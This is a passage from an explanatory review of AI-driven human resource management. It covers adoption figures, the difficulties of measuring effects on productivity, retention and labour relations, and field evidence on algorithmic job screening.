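# Does AI-driven human resource management improve productivity, retention and labour relations?

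## What is AI-driven human resource management, and how common is it?

AI-driven human resource management means making or supporting decisions about hiring and managing staff with software that predicts, scores, recommends or converses. An employer may use it to rank job applications, hold a first interview, draw up next week's rota or estimate who is about to resign. It overlaps with algorithmic management, in which software wholly or partly automates a manager's tasks of instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. However, software that only ranks CVs is not algorithmic management, and many algorithmic management programs use nothing an engineer would call AI.

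Much of the technology behind AI-driven human resource management is older than the current excitement about AI. *AI in human resource management* (Berg and Johnston, 2025), a working paper of the International Labour Organization, traces computer scheduling to 1959, when Kelley and Walker proposed using computers to order the jobs in large projects. Recruitment moved online in the mid-1990s, which made applying so easy that employers soon needed software to sort the applications. Programs that generate text and conversation came last, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management?* (Kalff and Simbeck, 2026) describes how quickly HR departments in Germany adopted them.

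Employers hope the tools will raise productivity and improve retention, the share of workers still employed after a stated time, such as 90 days. The tools may also change labour relations, meaning how an employer and its workers deal with each other, both individually and through unions or works councils (elected bodies that represent employees in countries such as Germany).

### From application to exit

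Software may affect a woman's chances of getting a call-centre job before she knows of the vacancy, because the website that carries the advertisement controls which users see it. Berg and Johnston describe an experiment in which Lambrecht and Tucker placed a gender-neutral advertisement for technical jobs on Facebook and found that fewer women than men saw it. Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation was that the site's software was designed to get the most views per dollar, and showing advertisements to women cost more.

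Once a candidate applies, a program compares her CV with criteria that the employer chose or that the program derived from earlier records. A careless criterion can exclude qualified people. Berg and Johnston cite a filter that rejected a qualified engineer because he held a Bachelor of Arts in engineering rather than a Bachelor of Science. The candidate may then have to play a game, such as one in which applicants pump up a digital balloon for a reward while software infers their appetite for risk and their reaction time. In the interview that follows, a bot can ask her set questions on video and score her vocabulary, tone of voice and eye movements. In 2024 the Treasury Board of Canada ran a pilot to find recruits with a "growth mindset". Its supplier's system transcribed each candidate's answers and gave higher scores for using more words from a list that included "growth", "development"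 and "learning".

If she gets the job, software may also schedule her shifts. It forecasts demand from past peaks, seasons and local events, then assigns shifts to match, within the limits of the law and of people's qualifications and preferences. Another program may choose her callers. Some call centres use past calls to build profiles of agents and customers, then pair them to get the result the company wants, such as a sale or a solved problem. Monitoring software logs the number and length of her calls, and voice-recognition tools follow the conversation and prompt her during the call on what to say and how she sounds.

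In a warehouse, software directs a "picker" to a shelf, and the picker scans the item. The scans are used to measure how fast the picker works, and the employer can set a target based on that speed. According to Berg and Johnston, a worker who falls below the minimum may get a message to speed up, or may be disciplined.

Software then helps appraise her work and suggests training. It may also assign her a flight-risk score, a model's estimate of the chance that a current employee will quit within a given period. When she leaves, software can draft her leaving certificate and add her case to an analysis of exit trends. Kalff and Simbeck found tools for all these stages in the research literature, but this worker is a composite. The German companies they studied used AI only for particular tasks, and more than a fifth of the 410 HR managers they surveyed in February 2025 said their department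 used none.

### Rules, predictions and conversation

These steps use quite different technologies. The simplest is a fixed rule written by a person, such as "no shift longer than ten hours" or "no applicant without a driving licence". The rule works the same way every time until somebody edits it, and anyone with access to it can see why it produced a given result.

Developers build a predictive model from data on people the firm has employed, such as their applications or test results, together with an outcome such as sales or length of service. The model finds the combinations of traits that went with that outcome and scores new people by the same pattern. This takes a lot of records, which is one reason why, in Kalff and Simbeck's interviews, many small and medium-sized firms saw no quick return from such systems.

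A language-model agent holds conversations using a large language model, which is software trained on an enormous body of text to produce fitting replies. It needs little or no company data. It can interview an applicant and follow up on her answers, explain the holiday policy, or turn a supervisor's notes into written feedback. Staff can also start using one without asking anybody. Of the 410 managers in Kalff and Simbeck's survey, 183 reported informal use of AI tools, regardless of their employer's policy. Staff can't adopt a flight-risk model this way, because it depends on company records and an official roll-out.

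Evidence about one of these technologies may not apply to another, because they succeed and fail for different reasons. For example, evidence that an AI interviewer picks good call-centre agents does not show that the same company's flight-risk scores are accurate. A fixed rule fails when the rule itself is bad. A predictive model fails when new applicants differ from the staff it was trained on, or when the recorded outcome was a poor measure of good work, so a model that predicts well at one firm may be useless at another. A conversational agent changes what people say, so a study of it has to examine the conversation as well as the score. Performance also depends on the task, since software can count parcels much more easily than it can judge whether a phone call went well.

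Actual products mix the technologies. Berg and Johnston describe a multinational that spent two years on a machine-learning system for recruitment. The first pilot favoured candidates whom managers did not, so the developers asked managers to write down why they hired or rejected people, and retrained the system on those reasons. The final system combined human and machine judgement, and used simpler, linear statistics because people could explain the results.

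The label "AI" is a poor guide to what counts as AI-driven human resource management or how common it is. A seller of shift-planning software told Kalff and Simbeck that the term worked well as marketing. Some participants in their group discussions did not regard models of turnover (the rate at which workers leave) as "actual AI", because they associated the term with ChatGPT. There is also a motive to play the label down, because German works councils have a legal say over technology that can monitor employees, and they may scrutinise a tool less if it sounds less like AI.

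AI tools also differ in whether they advise managers or make decisions themselves. Berg and Johnston distinguish AI-assist interviews, in which a person reviews the software's recommendation, from AI-led interviews, in which the software selects candidates and nobody checks its choices. The same distinction applies to scheduling, appraisal and other uses. When software only advises, its effect depends on whether managers follow its recommendations or override them by deciding differently. When software decides, no one checks for mistakes before they affect workers.

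In practice, the line between advising and deciding is easy to blur. If a program ranks 500 applicants and the recruiter opens only the top 30 files, the software has rejected the other 470, even though a human formally made the choice. The HR managers whom Kalff and Simbeck interviewed often stressed that a human makes the final decision, but that is less reassuring when the human sees only a shortlist. Software can also advise workers. At BT, the British telecommunications company, managers used to assign repair jobs to field technicians. Now software offers each technician a list of suitable tasks, and the technician chooses.

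### The case for and the case against

These tools can give managers more information, since software can process all of a call centre's calls while a supervisor can listen to only a few a week. Software also applies the same criteria to every job application, which a tired recruiter may not. Some of the researchers whom Kalff and Simbeck review argue that discrimination is easier to detect and correct in an algorithm than in human habits. Most of the German managers Kalff and Simbeck surveyed saw efficiency, savings or smoother processes as their employer's main reason for adopting AI, and far fewer chose better-founded decisions. The head of HR at one software company told them that a tool had taken over the clerks' work of merging lists and spreadsheets, and that the clerks' jobs had gone. *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, a brief from the OECD, an economic organisation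 of mostly rich countries, reports that 60% of managers who use algorithmic tools say the quality of their decisions has improved.

One argument against AI-driven human resource management is that software records only what leaves a digital trace, and Berg and Johnston argue that such traces are often poor proxies for what an employer cares about. An employee whose Microsoft Teams status reads "away" may be hard at work on paper. Collecting more data does not solve this, since a million plays of the balloon game would still not show that the game predicts good work. Constant measurement may also put pressure on workers. In surveys described in the OECD's *AI and work*, among workers who reported AI-related data collection, 62% in finance and 56% in manufacturing felt more pressure to perform because of it. Workers can also lose trust, as when a freelancing platform changed its rating formula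 without notice or explanation and left people unable to tell how to improve. Berg and Johnston concede that human interviewers do not know what makes a good employee either. This weakens the argument about proxies, because an employer needs to know whether the software does better or worse than the manager it assists or replaces. Their paper is a critical review of the literature and cannot measure that.

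### How many employers use it

The most cited figures come from a 2024 OECD survey, reported in *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025). Researchers interviewed 6,047 mid-level managers by telephone at firms with 20 or more employees in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. They stratified the sample by firm size and sector and weighted the answers to make them representative. Managers said whether their firm provided any of 15 tools. Four instruct workers (for instance, by allocating schedules or assigning clients), seven monitor them and four evaluate them.

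In the United States, 90% of firms had at least one of the 15 tools. The average for the four European countries was 79%, from 76% in Italy to 81% in France, and in Japan it was 40%. Countries differed even more in the number of tools. In the United States, 76% of managers reported ten or more, whereas European firms most often had three to five and Japanese adopters typically had one. European firms were also more selective about the kind of tool. While 69% had software that instructs workers and 67% had software that monitors them, only 35% had software that evaluates them. Across all six countries, tools that reward good work (23%) were more common than tools that punish poor work (14%).

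These figures cover management tools whether or not they use AI. The OECD brief describes the tools as "not necessarily AI-powered", and its definition includes collecting data on workers without processing it. On that reading, a firm with an electronic time clock would count as an adopter. The definition is deliberately broad. In a literature review for Eurofound, the European Union's agency for research on working conditions, Riso and Adăscăliței also count simple rule-based programs as algorithmic management alongside self-learning ones (*Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue*, 2026). But this breadth makes the headline figure very sensitive to wording. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), sets the OECD results beside a 2024 survey of European enterprises that put algorithmic management at 14.5% of firms and a Eurobarometer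 poll with an average of 51.3%. The OECD list also excludes hiring, so it misses CV screening and AI interviews.

The best recent figure for AI in HR specifically comes from an American survey that SHRM, a professional body for HR staff, ran in December 2025. *The State of AI in HR 2026* (SHRM, 2026) reports that 39% of respondents said their organisation's HR function had adopted AI, and another 7% said it planned to within the year. Recruiting was the most common use, at 27%. The adoption rate was 60% among organisations with at least 5,000 employees and 33% among those with fewer than 100. These figures deserve some caution because SHRM drew on its own research panel and did not weight the answers, and the report gives the sample as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another.

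A sample of HR professionals also leaves out every business too small to employ one. The US Census Bureau surveys employers of all sizes, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that only 18% of firms used AI in any business function between November 2025 and January 2026. The questionnaire lists 15 functions, including human resources, according to *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy and Breaux, 2026). HR was not among the three most common. The third, IT, was reported by 41% of the firms that used AI, so no more than about 7% of all American firms used AI in HR. The share of workers whose employer uses it in HR is probably a good deal higher, because large firms are more likely to adopt AI. Weighting firms by employment raises the overall figure from 18% to 32%. Around one business in ten answered the Census survey,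 and some that did may not know that their recruitment software contains AI, since vendors often add it to products a firm already has.

*AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) includes a survey of individuals' AI use. Of the 1,725 people surveyed, all involved in hiring, 36.3% used AI for HR purposes at least weekly and 26.2% never did. Such a survey counts people as users even if they only ask a chatbot to polish a job advertisement and never use it to make decisions about applicants.

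Many organisations that adopt AI do not formally assess the results. In the SHRM survey, 56% reported having no formal measure of whether their spending on AI had succeeded.

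## How can an effect on productivity, retention or labour relations be measured?

An employer that wants to assess a tool has to decide what to measure and whom to compare, and either choice can change the result.

### What the usual measures miss

Output per hour is the most direct measure of productivity. It works well where units of work are similar, as with items picked in a warehouse, but it does not measure quality or strain on the worker. Call centres often use handling time, the minutes an agent spends on each call. Handling time falls when agents solve problems faster, but also when they end calls early or pass difficult customers to a colleague. Supervisors' ratings can cover work that nobody can count, but a supervisor who has seen the software's score may repeat it. Revenue is closer to what the firm wants, but an agent's sales also depend on the season and on which customers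 she gets.

Researchers can guard against some of this by measuring speed and quality together. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, tracked how fast agents replied and how often customers came back within ten minutes. In the first of five groups of agents, AI made replies about 12% faster and repeat contacts hardly changed, so the agents probably weren't just getting rid of customers. A single average for all agents would have hidden the result in the fifth group, where replies became about 9% slower and the repeat-contact rate rose by 3.5 percentage points.

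Retention is easy to calculate from payroll records, but a 30-day figure may cover little more than the training period. Retention rates also count quits and dismissals together, so a tool that helps managers spot poor performers could lower retention in a way the firm might want. Quits fall when other jobs are scarce, whatever software the firm uses.

Labour relations are the hardest of the three to measure. Formal complaints (grievances) may fall because conditions have improved or because workers no longer believe it is safe to complain. Strikes are too rare at most firms to compare over a year or two. Union membership changes with pay and politics as well as with software. Researchers can ask workers about trust directly in surveys, but these miss people who have already left, and workers who distrust their employer may not believe the survey is anonymous.

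### The people nobody hired

Whatever measure a firm uses to evaluate a hiring tool, it sees how well people perform only if it hires them, so it can't know how the people it rejected would have done. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this problem its name and used the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases him.

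In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020) examined whether an algorithm would have picked better people to interview than the recruiters did at a large American company that hires analysts and consultants. The company received 88,666 applications between January 2016 and April 2019. Its recruiters rejected about 95% of them on the CV alone and interviewed 4,892 applicants, about one in ten of whom were hired. The researchers could look up what happened to the algorithm's choices only when the recruiters had chosen the same applicants, because the company had no interview results for the people it rejected on their CVs.

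An employer can check whether software would have screened out its bad hires, but not whether it would have found good workers among the applicants the employer rejected, because it has no record of how they would have performed. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls the same difficulty at a company that made small loans. Repayment records showed whether the AI system was right when it was stricter than the loan officers, but when it was more lenient, there was no loan and therefore no record.

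Suppose that software picks 20 people from a pool of past applicants. The firm hired eight of them, and six of those eight stayed for a year. If the other 12 would all have left within a year, the retention rate for the software's picks is 30%. If they would all have stayed, it is 90%. The records alone can't narrow this range. The range is wider when more of the software's picks are people the firm didn't hire, so old data are least informative about the tools that would change hiring most.

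Li and colleagues tried three ways around the problem. They first looked only at interviewed applicants and checked whether those with high scores were more likely to be hired. This method is simple, but it doesn't account for recruiters' success in screening out unsuitable candidates before the interview.

They then used the results of interviewed applicants to estimate how similar applicants who were rejected would have done. This assumes that the data include everything important the recruiters saw, which is plausible here because the recruiters never met the applicants and worked from standardised online forms. It would be much less plausible for a manager who had talked to each candidate. Even when the data include everything important, standard corrections often fail, according to De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert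 consistency*. If recruiters always reject people with a certain background, there are no similar interviewees to learn from.

Their last method relied on the company assigning applications to recruiters at random. Some recruiters were much more generous than others, so whether a borderline candidate got an interview depended partly on who read her CV. If strict recruiters could spot hidden quality, the people they chose should have done better later. They did not, which supports the assumption behind the second method, but this comparison is informative only about borderline candidates.

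All three methods are also limited by the outcomes researchers have data on. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only a few workers, so their main measure of a good applicant was whether the company would offer them the job and they would accept. A model can predict this accurately without predicting how well the applicant would do the job.

### Why a good prediction may not improve a decision

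*Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates the steps between a prediction and its effect. A model produces a score, the organisation turns the score into a category such as "high risk", and a person decides what to do. Only that decision can affect the outcome. The process can fail at any step. Managers who get too many alerts may stop reading them, and a score that only confirms what a manager already knew does not change her decision.

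The action also has to work on the people the model selects. A rain forecast is useful by itself because everyone knows what an umbrella does. A forecast that an employee will quit is different, since nobody knows in advance whether a pay rise or a change of shift would keep her. Let Y(0) be 1 if an employee would stay without any help and 0 if she would leave, and let Y(1) be the same with help. For employees with characteristics X, a flight-risk model estimates the chance of staying without help:

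E[Y(0) | X]

To decide whom to help, the firm needs the difference that help would make:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X]

Ranking employees by their risk of leaving can give quite a different order from ranking them by how easy they are to keep. An employee who has already signed a contract elsewhere is at the highest risk, but a pay rise would be wasted on her. A colleague who is wavering has a lower risk score but may be much easier to keep.

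*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) reports a field experiment that encouraged over 53,000 American college students to renew their financial aid applications. In one year, nudging everybody raised early filing by 6.4 percentage points, from a base of 37%. Targeting the students least likely to file was detrimental, and targeting those in the middle worked best. The result may not carry over to employees, but it shows that an accurate ranking by risk can direct help to the wrong people.

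### Retention per applicant and retention per hire

Retention percentages can mislead because they have different denominators. In this invented example, a firm randomly assigns 2,000 applicants to a human or an AI interviewer.

| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | none |
| Hired | 100 | 120 | +20% |
| Still employed after 30 days | 70 | 85 | +21% |
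| Retention per applicant | 7.0% | 8.5% | +21% |
| Retention per hire | 70.0% | 70.8% | +1% |

Retention per applicant is the share of applicants hired multiplied by the share of hires who stay. With AI interviews, the first share rose from 10% to 12% and the second barely changed. The firm could truthfully announce that AI interviews raised retention by 21%, although nearly all the gain came from hiring more people.

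Retention per applicant measures how many lasting employees a firm gets from the same pool of applicants, which matters if it can't fill its vacancies. A firm that spends heavily on training has more reason to look at retention per hire, which shows whether a person hired this way is more likely to stay. A manager who counts departures would get a third impression, because 35 people left within the month instead of 30.

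Random assignment fully supports only the per-applicant comparison. It made the two groups of applicants alike at the start, but the two groups of hires may differ because the interview helped decide who was hired. Suppose 70 of 100 hires stay without the AI interviewer, and using it leads to the same 100 hires plus 40 more, half of whom stay. Retention per hire drops from 70% to about 64%, although nobody has become more likely to leave and the firm retains 20 more employees.

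The distinction matters for the interview experiment with 70,000 applicants in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026). The abstract of an earlier version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), reports that job starts rose by 18% and 30-day retention by 17% "among all applicants". This implies that those who started were about as likely to stay as before.

### How research designs compare

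A field experiment is the strongest design for measuring what a tool does to real workers, followed by a staggered roll-out, then a before-and-after comparison, and finally a one-off survey. Laboratory studies are hard to rank among these because they can be very good at isolating a cause but poor at showing its effect in a real job.

In a field experiment, researchers assign the tool at random, so other differences between the groups should even out if the groups are large enough. They still have to choose which effect to measure. *Better Together* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers advertised four real jobs, received 4,323 applications and invited every applicant to an AI interview. Only 1,108 completed it. The researchers then varied what recruiters saw about this same group, to test whether an AI report helps recruiters choose among people willing to spend 30 to 40 minutes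 in an AI interview. This design can't measure what a firm loses when the other applicants drop out, so a second experiment added the AI interview to a regular hiring process.

Experiments can also go wrong when the groups affect each other. If both groups of applicants compete for the same 50 vacancies, those with the AI interviewer may take jobs from the others, and the experiment would show a gain even though the firm hired no more people. When recruiters make the final decision, an experiment measures what the tool adds to their judgement. D'Amour explains that such data can only set bounds on how well the software would perform if it decided alone.

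When a company introduces a tool in stages, researchers can compare the teams that have it with those still waiting. *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025) studies a financial services company that introduced AI feedback for call-centre agents this way. The comparison is convincing if the early and late groups would have changed in the same way without the tool. It is less convincing if managers started with their keenest team, or with one that was having an unusually bad year and would have recovered anyway.

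Before-and-after comparisons have no comparison group, so a pay rise or a weaker job market can look like an effect of the software. Raji and colleagues say that comparing outcomes before and after a launch can at best help a firm decide whether to keep the system. It doesn't show whether the model, the managers or the action they took was responsible. A better variant compares people just above and just below a score that triggers some action, but its result holds only near that cut-off.

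A survey at one point in time can show how common a tool is and what people think of it, but it can rarely show what the tool caused. Zhao and Wei's September 2026 review of recruitment AI, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, describes a study of 438 people in China and Pakistan who had recently had an AI video interview. The study linked the experience to lower perceived transparency and less interest in pursuing the job. But it used convenience samples, relied on respondents' recollections, and had no randomised comparison group with human interviewers. Surveys of firms have a similar weakness, because well-run firms may be more likely both to buy software and to do well.

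A large dataset doesn't make up for a weak design. Zhao and Wei also cite an audit of about 497,000 records from a public employment agency. The audit found disparities by age and salary level, but could not separate the effects of the software from the effects of the staff and the data.

Laboratory studies and vignettes, which ask people to react to a described or simulated situation, often use random assignment too. *Skin-Deep Bias* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of four versions of a simulated job interview with an AI interviewer, to test whether sharing the interviewer's race and sex changed how they saw it. Such a study can show what causes an impression, but not whether real applicants would turn down a job because of it, since no job was at stake.

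### Few teams, short studies and chosen partners

A firm may give a coaching tool to two call centres with 1,000 agents in total and compare them with its other centres. Because each centre has its own manager and local job market, the study in effect has only two treated units, not 1,000. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated comparisons with 100 untreated units and a treatment that had no effect. A standard test should have given a false alarm 5% of the time. It did so 15% of the time with five treated units, 35% with two and 84% with one. The usual formula estimates how much treated units vary from those units alone, and one or two are too few for a reliable estimate. Adding more untreated centres does not fix this. Special methods can help, but they need stronger assumptions or may miss real effects.

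Short studies can understate or overstate an effect, because agents may work more slowly while they learn a new system or try harder while it is a novelty. A 30-day result also can't show whether workers stay for a year. When retention is measured at 30 days, the outcome for someone hired three weeks ago is still unknown, and counting her as a leaver would bias the result.

People may also change their behaviour because somebody is measuring them. If a firm starts timing calls on the day it introduces a coaching tool, agents may speed up because of the timer. Timing agents with and without the tool in the same way solves part of this problem, but agents can still learn to do whatever raises their score. The risk is greatest when the coaching software also produces the quality score, because agents may pick up phrases that it scores highly without serving customers any better.

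Finally, researchers usually need a partner firm, which has often chosen the tool and may have a stake in it. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, the partner tested its own AI interviewer, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). Random assignment keeps the comparison within the firm fair, but firms that expect a tool to fail are less likely to invite researchers in. Publishing a plan in advance makes it harder for researchers to report only the outcomes that improved. Jabarian and Henkel published theirs in *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI* in March 2025.

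### Matching the claim to the evidence

Zhao and Wei's review sets out how far each kind of evidence about recruitment software can go. It has six levels, paraphrased here.

| What researchers test | Main evidence needed | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|
| A document or one field in it | Correct extraction, traced to its source | The software reads CVs accurately |
| A candidate paired with a job | Accuracy on a clearly defined label, with errors by group | It predicts that label |
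| A list of candidates | Coverage of the whole pool and independent judgements of relevance | It finds and ranks relevant people |
| A full assessment of a candidate | Expert review, proof of job relevance, checks for unequal impact | Its assessment is a sound basis for selection |
| A whole recruiting task | Logged actions, verified completion, cost and human corrections | It does the task reliably |
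| What happens to people afterwards | Offers, starts, performance and retention, with a stated follow-up period | Outcomes differ when firms use it |

Claims further down the table require new evidence, not a more persuasive reading of the old evidence. For example, Zhao and Wei cite a live test in which a new ranking system for candidate searches raised the click-through conversion rate by 17.29%. That result supports a claim about how people behave on the platform, but it does not show whether anyone made a better hire. Even evidence at the last level does not establish cause by itself. To claim that a tool improved retention, researchers also need random assignment or a clear account of the assumptions that replace it.

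The levels describe how much of the hiring process a study covers, so a careful test of CV reading can be better research than a sloppy study of retention. The two authors developed the scheme themselves by synthesising 40 selected works. They built it for recruitment, and it has no level for grievances, trust or any other aspect of labour relations.

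## Does algorithmic screening select workers who perform better and stay longer?

At some employers, algorithmic screening has selected workers who perform better or stay longer. In the two strongest studies, a computerised test led a retail chain to hire people who stayed about 12% longer, and CV-screening software selected programmers who wrote more code than those chosen by human screeners. But both systems are older than today's language models, and a November 2026 study of three employers in Mexico suggests that a model which predicts retention well at one firm may be useless at another.

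### How a screening model is built

To build a predictive model for screening, a developer links past applicants' answers or CVs to a known outcome, such as whether each was still employed after 90 days, and tests the model on past applicants whose data were not used to fit it. The employer then sets a cut-off score for new applicants, or interviews them from the highest score down until it runs out of time.

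*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes how a large multinational built an algorithm to screen applicants for software engineering jobs. A program sorted the text of each CV into categories such as education, work experience and skills. It then reduced words to their stems, so that "swimmer" and "swimming" both counted as "swim", and recorded how often each stem appeared. This produced over a million variables per application, most of which the statistical method discarded. The developers trained the model on several hundred thousand applications from the previous four years to predict which applicants would receive a job offer. They set the cut-off at an estimated 10% chance of an offer, partly because the firm could not spare staff for more interviews.

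The choice of outcome matters because an applicant whom the interviewers would like may still leave within 90 days. A model that agrees with the hiring manager is not necessarily good either. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) analyses hiring in which software screens candidates and a manager then chooses among them. It proves mathematically that, if the accuracy of each stays the same, the average quality of hires falls as the software's and manager's scores become more closely correlated, within the range the proof covers. A tool that imitates the manager adds less information than one that judges differently, so it mostly saves her time.

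### A personality test in 1,363 shops

The best evidence on retention comes from an American retail chain that installed application kiosks in all its shops between June 1999 and June 2000. *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (Autor and Scarborough, 2008) uses the staggered roll-out to compare people hired with and without a computerised test. Before the kiosks, applicants filled in a short paper form, and shop managers phoned those they wanted to interview. At the kiosk, applicants also took a 100-item personality test that focused on conscientiousness, agreeableness and extroversion. Managers received each applicant's score and a colour: red for the lowest quarter of scores, yellow for the next quarter and green for the top half. Managers still made the decision, but the company strongly discouraged them from hiring "reds", who made up fewer than 1% of hires.

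The sample contains 25,561 people hired without the test and 8,363 hired with it. When Autor and Scarborough compared hires within the same shop, tested workers stayed 18.8 days longer, and the difference rose to 22.1 days when they also allowed for different trends in each state. This is about 12% of the average stay. A simple comparison across all shops gives only 8.8 days, which is too low because shops with high turnover hire more often and so supplied a disproportionate share of the tested workers. The median stay, which was 99 days across the sample, rose by eight or nine days.

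In a shop's first month or two with the system, 10% to 25% of new hires had not taken the test, so managers could have skipped it for people they already wanted. But Autor and Scarborough found a similar result when they used the date each shop adopted testing instead of who took the test. They also found no sign that workers' stays were already getting longer before the kiosks arrived.

The 12% is an effect of the whole kiosk system. Applicants also consented to a criminal background check, and the manager's report flagged problems and suggested interview questions, so the personality score may not account for the whole effect. Length of stay is an incomplete measure of productivity. Scarborough was affiliated with the parent company of the kiosks' supplier, although the supplier's data-sharing agreement put no limits on the conclusions except that they be factually accurate.

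Black applicants scored 0.19 standard deviations below White applicants on the test on average, and Hispanic applicants 0.12 below, but the racial mix of hires did not measurably change. Autor and Scarborough argue that this is because the test disadvantaged minority applicants no more than managers' informal judgement had. It helped managers choose better within each group instead of shifting jobs from one group to another. Black and White hires each stayed about 23 days longer when the test was used, and Hispanic hires 13 days longer, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

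### Finding candidates the recruiters missed

Software can also help employers find people who haven't applied. Horton (2017), in *The effects of algorithmic labor market recommendations*, ran a field experiment on oDesk, a website where employers hire freelancers. An algorithm recommended suitable candidates to some employers, who could invite them to apply. Employers with technical vacancies filled 20% more of them than the control group did. Horton found that the recommendations worked best for vacancies likely to attract few applicants, and found no evidence that the recommended workers displaced other candidates. The workers recruited this way resembled those whom employers recruited on their own, so the recommendations helped fill vacancies without finding a better kind of worker.

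Cowgill's experiment with the software engineers also tracked candidates after they were hired. The model scored about 40,000 applications and approved about 800. A random half of the approved candidates automatically got an interview, while the others went through the usual human screening. Neither the candidates nor their interviewers knew about the experiment.

On their own, human screeners chose about half of the candidates the software approved. Automatic interviews raised the share interviewed by 30 percentage points, adding candidates the screeners would have rejected. Of these extra interviewees, 37% passed, so automatic interviews led to about 11 more job offers for every 100 approved candidates.

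The extra candidates were 14% more likely to pass than those whom both the software and the screeners chose, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by the lines of code they added and deleted each day. If productivity follows a bell curve, that is like moving from the middle of the team to between the 58th and 66th percentile.

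Lines of code are a crude measure, since a good programmer may solve a problem in fewer of them. However, the company did not reward staff for writing more lines, and colleagues reviewed each contribution, so staff had little reason to pad their code. A bigger problem is that the March 2020 draft is unfinished. Some comparisons are left blank, and it gives no result for retention. In 2025 Cowgill still listed the study as a working paper.

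Cowgill argues that a model trained on a firm's past decisions can improve on them because recruiters are inconsistent. In an invented example, a recruiter repeatedly chooses between a graduate of a famous university and one of an obscure university. The obscure graduates would pass the interview 60% of the time, and the famous ones 20%. The recruiter prefers famous universities but picks the obscure graduate 30% of the time, perhaps because she is in a good mood. After 100 choices, the records contain 18 successful obscure graduates (30 × 0.6) and 14 successful famous ones (70 × 0.2). A model trained on these records will favour the obscure graduates, and the pass rate will rise from 32% to 60%.

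If the recruiter picks the obscure graduate only 20% of the time, the records contain 12 successes from obscure universities and 16 from famous ones. The model will then always choose the famous graduate, and the pass rate will fall from 28% to 20%. In general, let q be the share of choices in which the recruiter picks the better type, p₁ the pass rate of the better type and p₀ that of the worse. The model corrects the bias only if

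q × p₁ > (1 − q) × p₀

Hiring decisions that reflect a consistent prejudice are worse training data than those that reflect an erratic one. A model may also count inexperience against applicants and still benefit inexperienced people, if the recruiters it replaces penalised them more, so its weights alone are not enough to determine whom it helps.

### Choosing people the firm knows little about

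An employer doesn't have to depend on its recruiters' moods to learn about unfamiliar candidates. Li and colleagues, in the final version of their study, published in March 2026, compared two models using the records of the large company whose recruiters interviewed about one applicant in 20. The conventional model picked the applicants with the best estimated chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploring model added a bonus for uncertainty:

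score = estimated chance of being hired + bonus for uncertainty

If two applicants have the same estimated chance, the exploring model selects the one with the less familiar background, because the firm will learn more from interviewing her. The interview result then goes into the training data. If people like her do badly, both the estimate and the bonus for unfamiliarity fall, and the model stops selecting them.

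Li and colleagues let each model fill the same number of interview places as the recruiters had.

| | Recruiters | Conventional model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of interviewees hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |
| Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Female share of interviewees | 34% | 41% | 38% |

The shares hired under the two models are estimates, inferred from similar applicants who were interviewed. Hiring rates differed less among borderline applicants who got an interview only because a lenient recruiter happened to read their CVs. Among these, 8.5% of those in the top half of the exploring model's scores were hired, against 6.3% of those in the bottom half. For the conventional model, the figures were 8.5% and 5.6%. Both gaps are small relative to their margins of error. A smaller gap is expected, because a top-half score is much easier to get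 than a place on the model's shortlist, but the apparent tripling of the hiring rate depends mainly on the statistical inference.

The exploring model could use applicants' race and sex. When Li and colleagues removed this information, the Black or Hispanic share of interviewees fell from 24% to 14%, still higher than under the recruiters, and the estimated hiring rate fell slightly. They also tried a quota that made the conventional model's choices match the racial mix of the applicants. Under the quota, about 10% of interviewees would have been hired, no better than under the recruiters. Li and colleagues think this is because the quota forced the model to pick a fixed number from each group in every batch of 100 applicants, however strong or weak the batch was.

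None of this shows that the people chosen would have done the job better. Li and colleagues had ratings for only 180 of the people hired. Among them, those recruiters would have most wanted to interview were less likely to get the top rating, while the conventional model's scores were not clearly related to ratings. The data don't support the idea that recruiters passed over easy hires to find better workers, but the group is too small and too selected to show much more.

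A 2026 field experiment, *A Brave New World of Hiring*, tracked what later happened to applicants in the labour market. An AI assessment predicted their employment success substantially better than human recruiters did. However, finding work is a different outcome from performing well or staying at the firm that used the assessment.

### Unequal effects and legal liability

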